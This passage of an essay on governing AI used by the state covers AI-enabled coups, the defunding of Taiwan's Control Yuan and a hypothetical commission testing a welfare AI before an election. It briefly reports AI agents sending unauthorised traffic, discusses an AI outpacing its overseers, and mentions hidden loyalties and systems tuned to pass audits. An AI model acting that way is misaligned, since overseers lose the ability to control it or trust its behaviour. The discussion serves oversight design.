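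By their own account, Brazil's army and air force chiefs refused to help Bolsonaro, which software built to obey the president would not have done. But no government has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, and the argument depends on how far one could do so. Developers could also train systems to reject unlawful orders, which might make them more reliable than a frightened conscript. But whoever wrote the training instructions would then decide which orders count as unlawful. A milder danger, which requires no coup, is that a government needing fewer people to watch its opponents has fewer people who might leak what it is doing.

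### Companies and the government's own AI

A body that oversees AI companies needs less independence from ministers than one that oversees ministers' own use of AI. Ministers may neglect the danger from a company's model because they want investment, but they rarely gain from a disaster, so a regulator that answers to them can oversee companies tolerably well. But ministers could gain a great deal from using AI to profile opposition voters, and a rule against that is the kind of norm that guarantor institutions exist to protect.

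The two jobs overlap, because companies supply much of the government's AI. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* describes a dispute early in 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense then classified the company as a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as retaliation. Companies are therefore an unreliable check on a government that can punish them for refusing.

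The article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, calls for overseers who are independent of both companies and governments. The board reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, and its rulings on individual cases bind the company. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The article recommends that such bodies get their funding from a whole industry and choose their own members from open nominations. Letting a body choose its own members may be suitable for a board that reviews posts but not for one that could overrule a government.

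No AI oversight arrangement in place in late 2026 is a constitutional branch. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, where the danger of a coup is greatest. In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. That person would presumably answer to him.

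*Trump v. Slaughter* leaves Congress little room to create something stronger. A commission that could fine companies or halt a federal agency's AI would exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Congress could instead keep the body under its own control, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that officials removable by Congress cannot execute the laws. Without a constitutional amendment, an independent American body could therefore inspect the president's AI and publish its findings, but could not itself stop him from using it.

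### Taiwan's oversight branch

Taiwan has a constitutional branch for oversight, the Control Yuan, though it does not oversee AI in particular. Its recent history shows how politicians can disable such a body without abolishing it. The other branches are the executive, the legislature, the judiciary and one that runs civil-service examinations. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 632* (2007) quotes provisions that give the Control Yuan powers of "impeachment, censure and audit". The president nominates its 29 members, with the legislature's consent, for six-year terms. Citizens can bring it complaints about officials. It can accuse an official of misconduct, but a court decides the punishment, so its main powers are to investigate and publish.

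The Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, both opposed to President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party, control Taiwan's legislature. In 2025 they cut the Control Yuan's operating funds from NT$240 million to NT$10 million, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Control Yuan had to halt many investigations and said it could not pay its electricity or telephone bills, Taipei Times reported that March. It petitioned the Constitutional Court, but vacancies had left the court with eight judges and the legislature had set a quorum of ten. By June 2026 the Control Yuan had a backlog of 100,000 citizens' petitions, according to Lu's *The Cost of Government Deadlock*.

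The terms of all members of Taiwan's Control Yuan ended on 31 July 2026. The opposition parties had declined to recommend successors, and a KMT spokeswoman called the body a tool of the ruling party, according to Taipei Times (2026). Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026) reports that the legislature voted down the president's whole list on 29 September. Nearly all the nominees received 50 of the 57 votes they needed, with 60 against, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

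The legislature had left the Control Yuan empty once before, when it refused from 2005 to vote on an earlier president's nominees. The Constitutional Court held in 2007 that the legislature could not decline to act, but the seats stayed vacant until 2008, after a new president had taken office. In 2026 the legislature did vote, which arguably satisfied the ruling but left the Control Yuan empty again.

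The opposition accuses the Control Yuan of bias. The KMT's leader in the legislature said it ignored corruption in the government and pursued only the opposition, and compared it to the secret police of the Ming emperors. The vacancies made this complaint harder to answer. The Control Yuan said that without members it could not formally censure officials or publish those cases, but could still investigate Ko Wen-je, the TPP's former chairman, under the political donations law (Lin, Chen and Chin 2026, *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan*). This may be a correct reading of the law, but it meant censures of officials stopped while an investigation of an opposition politician could continue.

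Parties on both sides say they would like to abolish the Control Yuan. Focus Taiwan's *Cross-party support to abolish Control Yuan grows as nominee withdraws* (2026) reports that even the DPP, whose president was trying to fill the seats, called abolition its long-standing position. In August, KMT legislators proposed freezing the Control Yuan's appointments and budget first and amending the constitution later, according to Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026). The KMT had already proposed cutting another NT$300 million, which would take away the members' pay and benefits (Hioe, 2026).

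Formally abolishing Taiwan's Control Yuan would need the approval of three quarters of the legislature and more than half of all eligible voters. The voter threshold is about 9.65 million people, more than have ever voted for any candidate in Taiwan, according to United Daily News (2026). These requirements protect the body from abolition, but an ordinary majority is enough to neglect it. United Daily News reports that at a hearing in October, a lawyer argued that the Control Yuan lacked a popular mandate and should not have so much power, while a professor of public affairs said that the offices it had examined had improved greatly. Both could be right. But people who think the body has too much power should persuade voters to amend the constitution, which the legislature has avoided trying to do.

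Politicians could disable an AI commission even faster, because it would need to pay for computing power and for engineers who could earn far more elsewhere. Lu wants Taiwan to restore rules that let members stay until their replacements arrive, but Ecuador's electoral officials have stayed on for years this way. A limit of one extra year, after which a citizen panel fills the seat from qualified applicants, would prevent both long vacancies and indefinite stays. Staggered terms matter too. Lu warns that a party that wins both the presidency and the legislature in 2028 could fill every vacant seat at once.

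### A suspension six weeks before an election

Suppose a welfare ministry uses AI to decide claims for a winter fuel payment from two million households. Six weeks before an election, a seven-member commission tests the system with pairs of invented claims that differ only in address. Claims from marginal districts, which the governing party needs to win, seem to go through faster. The commission votes four to three to suspend the system. The government accuses the commission of stopping poor people's money to influence the election, and the opposition accuses the government of buying votes.

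The chance that the commission is right when it flags a system depends on how common rigging is as well as on how accurate the test is. Suppose 1 in 20 government systems is rigged to favour the governing party, and the test catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest systems. Out of 1,000 systems, it would flag 45 of the 50 rigged ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged systems, about 32 per cent, would be rigged.

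The objections to unelected power apply very differently depending on what the commission can do with this finding.

| Objection | Publish the finding | Delay, unless parliament overrides | Final veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission serves an elite or a party | It can embarrass a rival, but others can dispute the claim | It can time a delay to hurt the government | Whoever controls it controls which AI the state may use |
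| Officials must answer to someone elected | Ministers still decide | Ministers lose control until parliament acts | Nobody elected can reverse the decision before the vote |
| Equal citizens should have the last word | Voters decide, with more information | Their representatives decide, if they can meet | Four commissioners decide |
| Experts should not rule | Ministers may reject the advice | Parliament weighs the risk | Experts weigh it for everyone |

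Publication alone can do harm this close to a vote. Eleven days before the 2016 American presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau was examining newly found emails connected with Hillary Clinton. Two days before the vote, he said the emails had not changed the bureau's conclusions. Nobody can prove that this affected the result, but millions of people had already voted before his second letter. The commission should therefore publish its test's error rate, the ministry's reply and the three dissenting members' arguments.

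A power to delay gives parliament the last word only if parliament can meet. Britain's Parliament is dissolved 25 working days before polling day, so members would have about a week to override the commission. Spain avoids this gap by keeping a standing committee of the outgoing parliament. The voting rule is harder to settle. If a simple majority can override, the governing party can lift the suspension with its own votes, but if an override needs opposition votes, the opposition can hold up the payments until the election. A simple majority is better here because the governing party would have to vote in public to restore a suspect system, and voters could judge that vote within weeks.

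A final veto is hard to defend in this case. Four commissioners, with roughly one chance in three of being right, would decide whether two million households got their money on time. John Hart Ely's defence of unelected power does not justify the veto, because voters could still remove the government. His argument would justify a binding power if the same system were deleting names from the electoral roll, since the people it removed could not vote against the government responsible. An order to restore the names would also do little harm if the commission was wrong. A court should still have to confirm the order within a few days.

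### Secret evidence, speed and AI tools

Romania's judges relied partly on classified intelligence when they annulled an election, and an AI case can involve other secrets too. The supplier may say that the system's workings are a trade secret. The commission would also have reason to hide its invented claims, because a ministry that knew them could adjust the system to pass. Voters would then have to trust a result that neither they nor the ministry could check. The commission could reduce this problem by publishing the claims after each test and writing new ones for the next.

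Speed is also a problem, because auditors usually examine something that doesn't change during the audit. If a supplier updates the system every fortnight and the commission needs six weeks to test a version, the ministry will have installed three new versions by the time the commission finishes. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose publishing both the time to build and the time to check. Checking can be slow even from the inside. They recount that engineers at the AI company OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

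The commission would probably have to use AI to test the ministry's AI, and it could not fully check its own tool either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a future AI that governs people, so its argument applies to a commission only by analogy. Delegation works because people can monitor whoever acts for them. Rost argues that this relationship may reverse if the AI is far more capable than its overseers, since it would understand them better than they understood it. Parliaments, courts and auditors normally serve as separate checks, but they would start to fail together because they all depend on being able to see what the AI is doing.

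This problem can also arise on a smaller scale, without a superintelligent machine. If the commission, the court that reviews it and the parliamentary committee all rely on the same testing tool, a flaw in the tool will mislead all of them. The regress of guardians then returns in a new form, because another overseer using the same tool would be misled too.

### Rival testers, public records and expiry dates

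Rosenbacke and colleagues compare oversight to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. That rule works when a needless delay does little harm, but six weeks before an election it can do a great deal. Suppose three separate teams test the welfare ministry's system, each with the error rates given above.

| Who must find against the system | Rigged systems stopped | Honest systems stopped | Share of stopped systems that are rigged |
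|---|---|---|---|
| The only team | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Any one of three teams | 99.9% | 27% | 16% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 3% | 65% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% | 97% |

Requiring two teams out of three is better than a single test in every column. For a decision that could swing an election, it may be worth requiring all three, even though more rigged systems would get through. But the calculation assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. If they all use the same AI tool, they may be no better than one team, and the chance that a stopped system is rigged could fall back to about 32 per cent. Rival testers therefore need different tools as well as different people to appoint them.

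*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would split power more widely, among several levels of government and four "societal actors" (people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems). It counts AI as an actor because of its effects, without claiming that it is a person. Spreading oversight across levels would make it harder for one party to capture all of it. Treating AI as an actor is less helpful in an election dispute, because voters can't remove an AI system as they can a minister. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more useful on this point because they want a named person to be responsible for every important decision, and the decision to be recorded before anyone acts on it.

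They wrote mainly about companies, but a ministry could keep the same record. It would include the name of the official who approved the payment system, any objections raised beforehand and what happened to them. The public would see a summary, and the supervisor would see the full record. The government could classify a record's contents but never its existence, and it would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld. The record would not prove the system fair, but if the commission suspended the system, voters could at least learn whether the ministry had ignored a warning.

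Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that a power to stop a system is only "a claim" until someone has used or tested it. The ministry should therefore practise paying claims by hand before it switches the AI on. Without trained staff, a suspension would stop payments, and few commissioners or judges would dare to order one. Rehearsals also help to meet Rost's requirement that overriding a system should not demand more ability than the people doing it have, because officials can go back to paper forms without understanding the AI.

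Expiry dates are useful for the commission's decisions. A suspension, for example, could lapse after ten days unless a court renews it, so that a mistaken one lasts days instead of weeks. An expiry date for the commission itself is risky because a hostile majority in parliament could end it by not renewing its mandate, much as Taiwan's legislature has done with the Control Yuan. Parliament could instead review the commission every few years and leave its powers in place unless a majority votes openly to change them.

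### Whether a weak body would fail when needed

Anyone worried about AI-enabled coups could object that these limits would make the commission useless in the one situation it was created for. A leader who planned to stay in office after losing an election would ignore a published report, use his majority in parliament to override a delay, and know from an expiry date how long he had to wait.

This is true, but a would-be autocrat would ignore a veto too. A commission's order depends on people who will carry it out, and Davidson and his co-authors describe the danger that a leader would no longer need those people. A strong commission is also worth capturing. If Thailand's judges had been able to switch off any AI system that a government used, the side of politics that lost its prime ministers would probably have lost its AI systems too. A would-be autocrat who controlled such a commission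 could disable whatever AI the courts, the electoral commission or opposition-run cities relied on.

A strong power does much less harm if the commission uses it before a system goes into service. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking systems for hidden loyalties, sharing access to powerful AI among several groups, and training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, all of which have to happen long before a crisis. A commission could bar the army or police from installing a system that failed such checks, and require them to buy from more than one supplier. If the commission was wrong, the government would lose some time and money, but no party would lose votes. Parliament could still set the standard by ordinary law.

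The government could evade this by installing a system early and changing it just before the election. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Parliament could similarly forbid new AI systems, and major changes to existing ones, in welfare, policing and election administration in the three months before a vote. India's code of conduct stops governments from announcing new welfare schemes once an election has been called. A ministry could ask the rival testers to approve an urgent security fix. The commission would then only have to show that the ministry had changed the system without permission, which a court could check from the record in a day or two.
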